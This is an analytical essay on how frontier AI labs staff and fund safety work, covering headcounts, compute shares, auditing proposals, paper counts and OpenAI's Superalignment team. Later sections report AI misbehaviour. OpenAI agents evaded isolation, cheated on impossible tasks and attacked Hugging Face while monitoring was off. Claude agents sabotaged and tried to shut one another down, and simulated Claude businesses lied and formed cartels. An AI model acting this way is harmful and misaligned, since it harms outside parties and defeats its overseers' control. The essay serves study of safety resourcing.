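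Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the labs' safety staff for her March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, after the labs declined to give her their staff numbers. According to the full column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

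Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. Its broad definition of safety covered aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis, so only some of the 373 would be the kind of researchers who study deceptive models.

The count could be too high or too low. It probably misses people who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety. But it also includes fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults, and many of these people are probably not full-time employees. A generic title such as "member of technical staff" could cause errors in either direction because it doesn't describe the person's work.

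The total of 11,000 also includes salespeople, lawyers and office staff. If 4,000 of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers (an invented number), the 373 would equal about 9% of that group.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people there work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. This objection is plausible because some safety work happens within other teams. But even if Glass.ai found only one in three of the labs' safety staff, the true share would be only about 10%. A lab could settle the argument by publishing its own count, though it would first have to decide which staff to include.

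If the count for Anthropic is anywhere near right, minimum team size is a bigger obstacle than the earlier example of a lab with 400 safety staff suggested. Under the proportional rule, a lab with 119 safety staff would assign two or three people to a problem that carries 2% of the weighted risk, and a problem would need to carry about 4% to get five. On the same assumptions as before, the share of risk below which the lab should assign nobody rises from about 0.8% to about 2.6%. A lab with 119 safety staff could therefore reasonably leave to others some problems that a lab with 400 ought to cover.

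Small teams can still achieve a lot. Olson points out that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which won the company's chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. She mentions it as an example of a humanitarian project that brought a company more attention than the project's size would suggest. It is equally good evidence for the labs' defenders, since the project succeeded with so few people.

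In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than Glass.ai had found in all of the company's safety roles. Depending on how safety staff are defined, the move more than doubled their number or barely changed it. Security engineers reduce a serious risk by preventing model theft, while reliability engineers mostly keep the service running. Customers want all three kinds of work, so the transfer fits the commercial view well. It also suggests a large lab can find people quickly when its leaders want to, although a product engineer may not have the skills to study AI welfare or build model organisms.

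### Job adverts and the wider field

Job adverts hint at where the labs plan to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work accounted for 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson gave no separate figure for safety roles, which probably fall partly under research and partly under engineering and security.

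They also warn that adverts describe the people a company wants to hire, not the people it has. A single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Adverts can also miss work on niche problems entirely, because a team of eight that is the right size and keeps its staff will not advertise.

Job adverts are more useful for spotting small new projects. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 openings at OpenAI for a consumer device, seven in robotics, two for social products and one for a jobs platform. They also report that 21 chip-related roles made up 3% of OpenAI's openings, which implies a total of roughly 700. So a large lab does start projects with very few people, which counts against the simplest version of the size view. But its leaders may expect those projects to become big businesses, which nobody expects of a niche safety team. A similar search for openings in multi-agent safety or AI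 welfare would be a fairer test.

The field outside the labs is small too. An informal tally from September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400 in total.

The tally listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic, from about six months later, is three times as high. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but Glass.ai also used a much broader definition. Critics of the tally noted that it left out academics and others who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. It also overcounted in places, because some of the policy centres it included work mostly on other subjects, and one organisation appears twice with different headcounts. One critic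 expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

### Anthropic's compute in one week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed three things that labs could measure and report, including how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of work that counted as safety.

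The 6% is a share of research and development, so the total excludes the compute Anthropic uses to answer customers. The figure is easy to misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring usually means checking what models do while people use them, which is different from research on how to make them safe.

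News outlets also disagree about what the 12% measures. According to Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, safety took about 12% of the compute in AI-driven research, where AI agents do much of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. The first reading is probably right, since Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of Anthropic's post, also lists the 12% as a safety share.

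On that reading, the two figures together reveal something about the rest of the research. Let *f* be the fraction of research compute that is AI-driven, and *y* safety's share of the remainder:

0.12 × *f* + *y* × (1 − *f*) = 0.06

Because *y* cannot be negative, AI-driven work used at most half of the research compute. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remainder was 4%, a third of its share of AI-driven work. Perhaps safety researchers at Anthropic rely on agents more than their colleagues do. Or the largest training runs may not count as AI-driven, which would lower safety's share of the remainder even if all researchers relied on agents equally.

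Business Today reports that Anthropic called its estimates conservative and acknowledged that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on processors. Safety research also usually needs less compute than training the largest models. A 6% figure could therefore mean that safety teams have all the compute they can use or that they have had half their requests refused. The number of requests the lab turned down would show which is true.

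Safety's share of compute in a single week may not be typical. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 6 units of compute a week and the rest of its research uses 94, including 44 for one big training run. When the run ends, the lab uses those processors to serve customers. Safety's share of research compute then rises from 6% to nearly 11%, although the safety teams' work hasn't changed.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable split. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, but that promise doesn't show how much it actually used for safety.

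### The call for one third

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's is a share of compute, and research budgets also pay for salaries. "Ethical use" may also cover subjects that Anthropic did not count, such as fairness.

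Whether a share of the budget differs much from a share of compute depends on how a lab spends its money. A hypothetical lab might spend $9 billion of its $10 billion research budget on compute and $1 billion on people. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the payroll, it receives $740 million, or 7.4% of the budget. Even if every researcher at the lab worked on safety, safety would still need about 26% of the compute to reach a third of the budget. At a lab like this, meeting the call for a third of the budget would mainly mean giving safety more compute, but many safety problems need people more than compute.

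Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors argued that AI's capabilities were advancing much faster than methods for controlling it, and that safety should receive funding comparable to capabilities. They did not calculate the figure of one-third from estimates of what the extra spending would achieve. Their argument is a reason to spend more, but it would support a quarter or a half about as well.

Logarithmic returns make it possible to work out what one would have to believe. If doubling safety research is worth *S* and doubling capabilities research is worth *C*, the best share for safety is

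*S* / (*S* + *C*)

Giving safety a one-third share is right if doubling capabilities research is worth twice as much as doubling safety research, and a 6% share is right if it is worth about 16 times as much. A lab that counts its own profits will value capabilities research more than the public would, and it will value safety research less because it captures only part of the benefit. Both errors lower the share it gives to safety. Nobody has measured either value, so one third is best understood as a judgement by people who know the field well.

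### How auditors could check a lab's figures

Requiring labs to devote a certain fraction of their staff and compute to safety would give them a reason to stretch the definition of safety, and somebody would have to check their accounts. Compute is easier to check than staff time. Anthropic describes it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A lab can record every job that runs on its processors, but it has no comparable record of how its engineers spend their time.

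Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a complete system of accounts. Their aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and to let outsiders confirm that labs have moved it. The system has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), with details that depend on the type of job. For a research job, the log records its owner, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the data later feeds into training.
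2. The lab converts different processors into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the lab estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects.
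4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish these figures where misreporting carries penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that labs publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later moving to financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have good reason to check it before publication.

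They give an example of what a lab might disclose:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

In this example, non-capabilities research gets 4% of all compute and 5.9% (4/68) of research compute. The second figure is almost the same as Anthropic's. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety work brings safety to 8% of all compute. The lab could truthfully announce 4%, 6% or 8%, so readers comparing two labs need to know which calculation each one used.

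The hardest step is sorting jobs into safety and capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Under that rule, reinforcement learning from human feedback would usually count as capabilities research. Many labs would prefer a rule that counts more work as safety.

Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research compute on work that only improves safety and another 20% on training that makes its models both safer and more useful. It can report its safety share as either 6% or 26%, depending on whether it counts the second category. If a regulator required one third, the lab's managers would use the broader definition and then look for about another 7% to relabel as safety. Dean and Larsen's strict rule prevents this, but it also gives a lab no credit for safety work that improves its products.

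Dean and Larsen expect categories to drift under pressure, so work can be relabelled even when nobody means to deceive. They also worry about capabilities research on outside processors that the accounts don't cover. They think their basic method is too weak to verify an enforced slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if a lab tried hard to cheat.

That would be accurate enough for their purpose. In their examples, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, and an auditor could hardly miss a change that large. But if the 6% refers to a lab's total compute, it is larger than the 4% the table lists for all non-capabilities research. An auditor could confirm that the lab had slowed down but could not reliably tell whether it had doubled its safety research.

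Anthropic's own estimate would be simpler to check. According to Park's summary, outsiders would need the category definitions and would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'.

Even when a lab gives an outside evaluator good access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, could freely publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers, so readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement. A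 lab would have less reason to redact the number of people working on AI welfare, since a rival could do little with it.

### The missing breakdown by problem

Even audited totals would not show how much goes to small but important problems. Two labs could each devote 6% of their research compute to safety, but one might spread it over 50 problems while the other uses it all on jailbreaks and interpretability. A lab could also meet the one-third target without assigning anyone to multi-agent safety. No frontier lab appears to have published a breakdown of its safety staff or compute by problem.

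The available evidence is fragmentary. Olson reports that one person was the primary author of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's 84-page set of moral guidelines for the model. The 2025 tally of the wider field lists two groups under multi-agent alignment, with a combined 11 people, or less than 2% of the technical total. However, it assigns each organisation to a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers are listed under interpretability, including any who work on model organisms. Anyone studying multi-agent safety at a large lab would be just as hard to identify from the tally.

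Dean and Larsen's random sample of projects would help a little. They propose choosing projects in proportion to the compute they use, so a project with 1% of the lab's non-capabilities compute would have about a 26% chance of being among the 30 sampled. With a report every two weeks, it would appear about seven times a year, while a project with 0.1% would appear less than once a year on average. Readers could therefore miss a well-staffed team that needs few processors. Giving every project the same chance of selection, or choosing projects by the number of people on them, would fix this.

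A better disclosure would list every safety problem the lab recognises, including those with no resources, and give the full-time staff, approved openings and compute for each. A separate column would estimate the hours spent on embedded work. If the lab also briefly explained why any problem had no resources, outsiders could distinguish problems it had studied and set aside from those nobody there had considered.

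## Which safety problems receive the work

No frontier lab breaks down its safety staff by problem, so the closest substitute is a count of its published papers on each problem. Outsiders can make this count without the lab's help because papers list their subject and their authors' employers. One such count, from 2024, also included a prediction of which problems the labs would keep neglecting.

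### Eighty papers from three labs

In September 2024 Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They drew up 11 categories of research after reading earlier agendas and consulting experts. Each paper had to date from January 2022 to July 2024 and be relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It also had to appear on a lab's website or have a first author who worked at the lab. The researchers searched the websites by hand and wrote a program to search a preprint server for titles with certain safety terms. They kept 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

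An error in their code had wrongly excluded some papers from the first version, and they finalised a corrected one on 25 September. These are the corrected counts, with a summary of what Delaney and colleagues thought a lab could gain from each kind of research:

| Area | Papers | Likely gain for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots, fewer offensive answers |
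| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, readiness for regulation, indirect help with design |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Access to high-stakes uses, fewer embarrassing failures |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little for now, and possibly less capable agents |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products |
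| Safety by design | 2 | Little while current methods keep working |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law, but no more useful models |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little, with a risk of bad publicity and liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that deal well with other agents |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Little, beyond being able to use riskier models |

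Human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. Model organisms account for 1%, and multi-agent safety for none.

A single paper on model organisms may not be too few. If the problem deserved 2% of the labs' safety research, it would get 1.6 papers out of 80 under the proportional rule. Numbers this small are not enough to distinguish a neglected problem from one that has about the right amount of work.

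### Papers that the count missed

Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the data missed about half of his team's output. He was commenting on *IAPS*, a 2024 forum post by Stein-Perlman that linked to the study. Conmy listed three missing papers and two blog posts that he thought were as good as some Anthropic updates that the study counted. He added two more papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as broadly as the study defined human feedback.

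Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link on the company's website. He said adding them by hand would have been unfair to the other labs, whose missing papers nobody had listed. He had included Anthropic's updates because Anthropic's site called them papers.

The objection barely affects the large categories but matters much more for the small ones. Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total and leave it in second place. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their search also missed relevant DeepMind work on how AI agents cooperate, including a set of tests called Melting Pot. Adding five such papers would raise multi-agent safety from zero to 6%, ahead of honest AI. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which did not describe its work as safety.

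Assigning each paper to one category also hides some work. Under power-seeking, Delaney and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they note that it overlaps with the model organisms category. The count is therefore good evidence that the labs published a lot on human feedback and interpretability, but it can understate their work on other problems.

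### Size or commercial return

Of the 80 papers, 50 are on human feedback, robustness or safety evaluations, which each offer a lab a fairly direct return. Six are on power-seeking, safety by design, model organisms or control, which offer little return. This pattern fits the view that labs fund the safety work that brings them a return, but the same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so one task may have influenced the other.

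Commercial incentives explain the number of papers less well in two areas. Honest AI would make products more reliable, yet the labs published only three papers on it, though Delaney and colleagues point out that labs have good reason to keep such research from competitors. The labs published 19 papers on interpretability, even though its commercial return is indirect. Anthropic wrote at least 12 of them, so one lab's preferences can substantially raise the count for a whole area.

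Paper counts are harder to use against the size view, because they do not show how many people a problem needs. The most useful case is safety by design, which means looking for ways to build AI that are safer from the start than today's deep learning, for example by proving mathematically that a system's risk is below some threshold. This work could occupy a great many researchers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed one version of it with £59 million, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams of experts in category theory and formal verification, areas of mathematics and computer science that such proofs draw on.

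Large labs published only two papers on this problem. If they passed over problems only because they were small, they should have been interested in this one, so the low count favours the commercial view. A defender of the labs could still argue that they judged the research correctly. Some reviewers told Delaney and colleagues that it was particularly ambitious, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of one branch of it, had moved away from that branch because it doubted that results would come in time.

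Delaney and colleagues predicted that labs would continue to find safety by design unattractive because it is slow and does not suit their business models. ARIA's programme is consistent with that prediction, since a government agency is funding work that the labs had little reason to do. The programme does not show whether the labs have since started more of this work themselves.

### Harm after a product's release

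Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They kept only papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of a long list of words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "testing", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to select the papers that were actually about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and used a model to sort these into eight categories.

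The figures for high-stakes areas, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', come from a separate keyword search. They are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. They are also weighted by authorship, so a paper with half its authors at a company counts as half a company paper.

A keyword search can pick up papers that aren't about safety. For example, a paper that mentions hospitals may be about how well a model reads medical notes, with no discussion of danger. Only 26% of the papers in the medical group and 18% of those in the finance group also counted as safety research.

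The breakdown by subject says more about incentives than the totals do:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 |

The universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but almost the same number on accuracy. Excluding accuracy, the high-stakes areas make up about 3% of company papers and 5% of university papers. Customers notice false answers, but they are less likely to notice when a chatbot makes someone else believe a rumour. So the companies seem to do relatively more work on the faults that cost them sales, as the commercial view predicts. The gap in medicine is harder to interpret because some of the universities have medical schools.

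Strauss and colleagues also argue that a philosophy concerned with existential risk led researchers to look for danger inside the model and overlook how people use it. If they are right, some of the neglect comes from the beliefs of the people who built the field, rather than from size or profit. The same kind of influence may explain Anthropic's interpretability papers.

Research outside the labs is also concentrated in a few areas. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, mostly from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Interpretability accounted for 35% of them, red teaming for 19% and alignment training for 18%. Fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. Nearly 94% relied on automated measurements, which are quick to run and easy for reviewers to check. Academics with no product to sell have also done almost no work on some problems,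 so a lab's revenue cannot be the only reason these problems are neglected.

### What papers cannot show

Labs do a lot of safety work that never becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies use such filters widely. The publication record therefore understates how much work goes into them.

A lab may publish few papers on a safety problem because it keeps its work private. Publishing a defence against misuse may help people who want to get around it, and publishing a method that also improves the product helps competitors. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have been holding research back for competitive reasons. When a lab withholds research, a fall in its paper count is weak evidence of how many people work on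 safety there.

Secrecy is less likely to explain the lack of published work on some problems than on others. A lab that had found a way to make its agents deal safely with another company's agents would usually want that company to know. A lab would also usually want to share evidence that a common safety technique fails on deceptive models. Labs may have legal or reputational reasons to keep quiet about model organisms, but those reasons would also discourage them from doing the research.

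Counting papers also treats them as equal, even though one that changes how every lab trains its models is worth more than ten that nobody uses. Stein-Perlman calls the method crude for this reason, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied to his post, also did not think it was a good strategy.

Any count of papers also goes out of date quickly. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the number of safety papers on generative AI at leading conferences rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, and their share of all papers there rose from 9% to 12%. A subject with no papers in mid-2024 could have dozens two years later.

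### Model organisms since 2024

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms to remain unattractive to labs, with the possible exception of Anthropic.

Nobody appears to have repeated their count for a later period. Strauss and colleagues' data run eight months longer, but their alignment category combines deception, power-seeking and ordinary training methods, so it would not show growth in research on model organisms. It is therefore unclear whether labs in general have made this research a regular line of work.

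Anthropic has at least continued with closely related experiments. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes one in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase. The agents tried to shut one another down and resorted to sabotage. In another case, Claude models lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business. Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular kinds of training, and it disappeared when the company left them out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

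In both cases, a lab investigated bad behaviour in its own models and disclosed it publicly, which Delaney and colleagues thought most labs would be nervous about doing. Neither case is a model organism in the strict sense. In the first, researchers put Claude in a situation that produced the behaviour, and in the second, the behaviour was a side effect of training.

Anthropic's interest in such work fits the influence of its founders' and researchers' values better than it fits the size or commercial views. The experiments are also cheap, so a lab's leaders give up little by allowing them. The power view might also explain this interest if a senior person at Anthropic protected the budget, but a list of publications does not show who argued for what.

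The commercial case against the research may also be overstated. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that the results could make regulation less likely. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. A lab that expected this outcome would have a business reason to do the research.

### Multi-agent safety since 2024

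The prediction about multi-agent safety has proved less accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected agents to make the subject more relevant, but they listed it among the areas where incentives would not shift strongly. As a sign of interest among senior figures at the developers, they mentioned that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the area.

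Research on multi-agent risks had a clear outline by early 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts these risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it, as when two self-driving cars collide. Conflict comes from incompatible goals. Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else, for instance when pricing programs keep prices high. The paper also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including differences in what agents know and their inability to make binding commitments.

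Google DeepMind, at least, has since published research of its own. Its June 2026 call for proposals refers to a 2025 framework and to later work on the traps that agents can meet in hostile environments. According to Technion's notice of the call, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), one of three papers that inspired the call was Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety".

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers outside applicants grants of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The fund would cover ten grants at the higher limit or about 33 at the lower one. Applicants can propose test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, stronger systems for identity and reputation, or ways to monitor agents at scale. The funders expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

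Testing has lagged behind. Google DeepMind acknowledges that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. In August 2026, Anderson found only a few multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents in which labs report a model's test results and risks. They were some basic tests of multi-agent abilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. His employer funds research on multi-agent safety, so he has an interest in pointing out gaps, but anyone can check his claim against the cards.

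These developments mostly support the commercial view. Researchers published little safety work on the subject while agents were a research project, and more once labs expected to sell millions of them. But the danger grew over the same period, so a lab that allocated resources purely by risk would also have done more. Google DeepMind's choice to share the cost with charities and a government agency is stronger evidence, because every developer of agents would benefit from common rules for identity and reputation, so no single lab can keep much of the return.

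The size view explains this case less well. A large company took up a subject it had published little about, partly because it thought the problem was too big for one lab. But a grant to a university does not show that any lab has enlarged its own multi-agent team, and no lab has said how many people it has working on the subject.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A month after the call for proposals, AI agents caused a serious incident at OpenAI. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and it intended the agents to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on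 to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to cheat and began to share what they learned. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results would help the group. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked, and that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

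Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, on contract from Redwood Research, had unusual access for the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the communication of the agents under investigation was also missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

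Researchers had described this kind of multi-agent failure in advance. Anderson quotes Hammond and co-authors' warning that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member has. He argues that a group can be unsafe even when each agent would be safe alone, and that tests of single agents cannot show how a large group will develop. In this case, agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were already doing it.

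More research on multi-agent safety might not have prevented the attack, since a published warning already existed and was not enough. Anderson reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer requests related to hacking. Ordinary monitoring might have caught the agents without new research. Most of the agents that found the message board seem to have already been looking for ways to cheat, so better training of individual agents might have helped as much as research on groups of agents.

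The investigation cannot settle the matter either. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the report that the agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier events, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to fix them from the investigation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which suggests that someone watching for this behaviour could have had two months' notice. Whether OpenAI had assigned anyone to watch for it is not public.

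The incident is evidence against the view that labs already resource small problems well enough, because it shows that interactions between agents could cause real harm when labs hardly tested for them. It is weaker evidence about why labs did so little testing. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company, so a simple lack of commercial incentive does not explain the gap. Cyert and March's account fits better: companies deal with a problem only after it has caused trouble. If that account is right, OpenAI is likely to put more people on multi-agent safety now than it did before July, and so are other labs that sell agents, since their customers have also read about the attack.

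## What happened to small safety teams

Paper counts show what a lab published on a problem, but not why it kept funding the work or stopped. Individual teams are better evidence of the lab's reasons, because reporters and former employees have described who backed some of them, who needed their results and how they ended. The most fully documented is OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company closed it about six months after the team's sponsor lost his influence, as the power view predicts.

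### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years and named two leaders: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them. Building such models, known as model organisms, is itself a niche safety problem.

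The team was only partly new. Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The compute was a bigger change. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Superalignment, with a few dozen people, therefore fits the definition of a niche effort by headcount but not by compute.

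In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several passages about the team from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for an in-house team instead. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". If he was right, the pledge helped the business by keeping employees who cared about safety, even if the research had no commercial use. OpenAI could get much of that benefit from the announcement alone, at least until those employees noticed how much compute the team had received.

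### What 20% could mean

One of the people who spoke to Kahn said that nobody had set out clearly how to calculate the 20%. The team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and the bulk in the last year. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100,000 processors, an invented number. The three readings then give the team very different amounts:

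| Reading | Processors in each of the first three years | Processors in the fourth year | Total processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1,000 to 2,000 | 14,000 to 17,000 | 20,000 |

During the team's ten months, OpenAI could have given it either 1,000 or 20,000 processors and still claimed to be on course to meet its pledge. The pledge also covered only compute that the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI later had 400,000 processors, the pledge would entitle the team to at most 20,000 of them, or 5%.

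All of Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

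If the 1% to 2% is a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it rules out the first two readings. The same is true if the total had since doubled, because 2% of 200,000 processors is 4,000, less than the 5,000 that a promise of 5% a year required. If the total had quadrupled, 2% would be 8,000, more than that promise required. Unless OpenAI's compute had grown that fast, the figure fits only a plan to supply most of the compute in the fourth year. Such a plan is hard to believe, because OpenAI closed the team in its first year.

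OpenAI could have fallen short of its pledge and still given the team the compute it needed. Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Spread evenly over four years and 25 people, a billion dollars is $10 million a year for each person. Even 1% to 2%, a twentieth to a tenth of the pledge, would be $500,000 to $1 million per person per year, which is arguably plenty for a small team. However, one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did have enough compute for some useful research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

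### Refused requests and the board crisis

The team could also ask for flex compute between quarterly budgets. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned these requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and delivered the news to Altman, but soon said publicly that he regretted his part in it. When Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work at the company. Some news reports said he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. They described him as the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Leike still ran the team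 but evidently lacked that influence.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike wrote in a series of posts that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people who remained that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work at the company.

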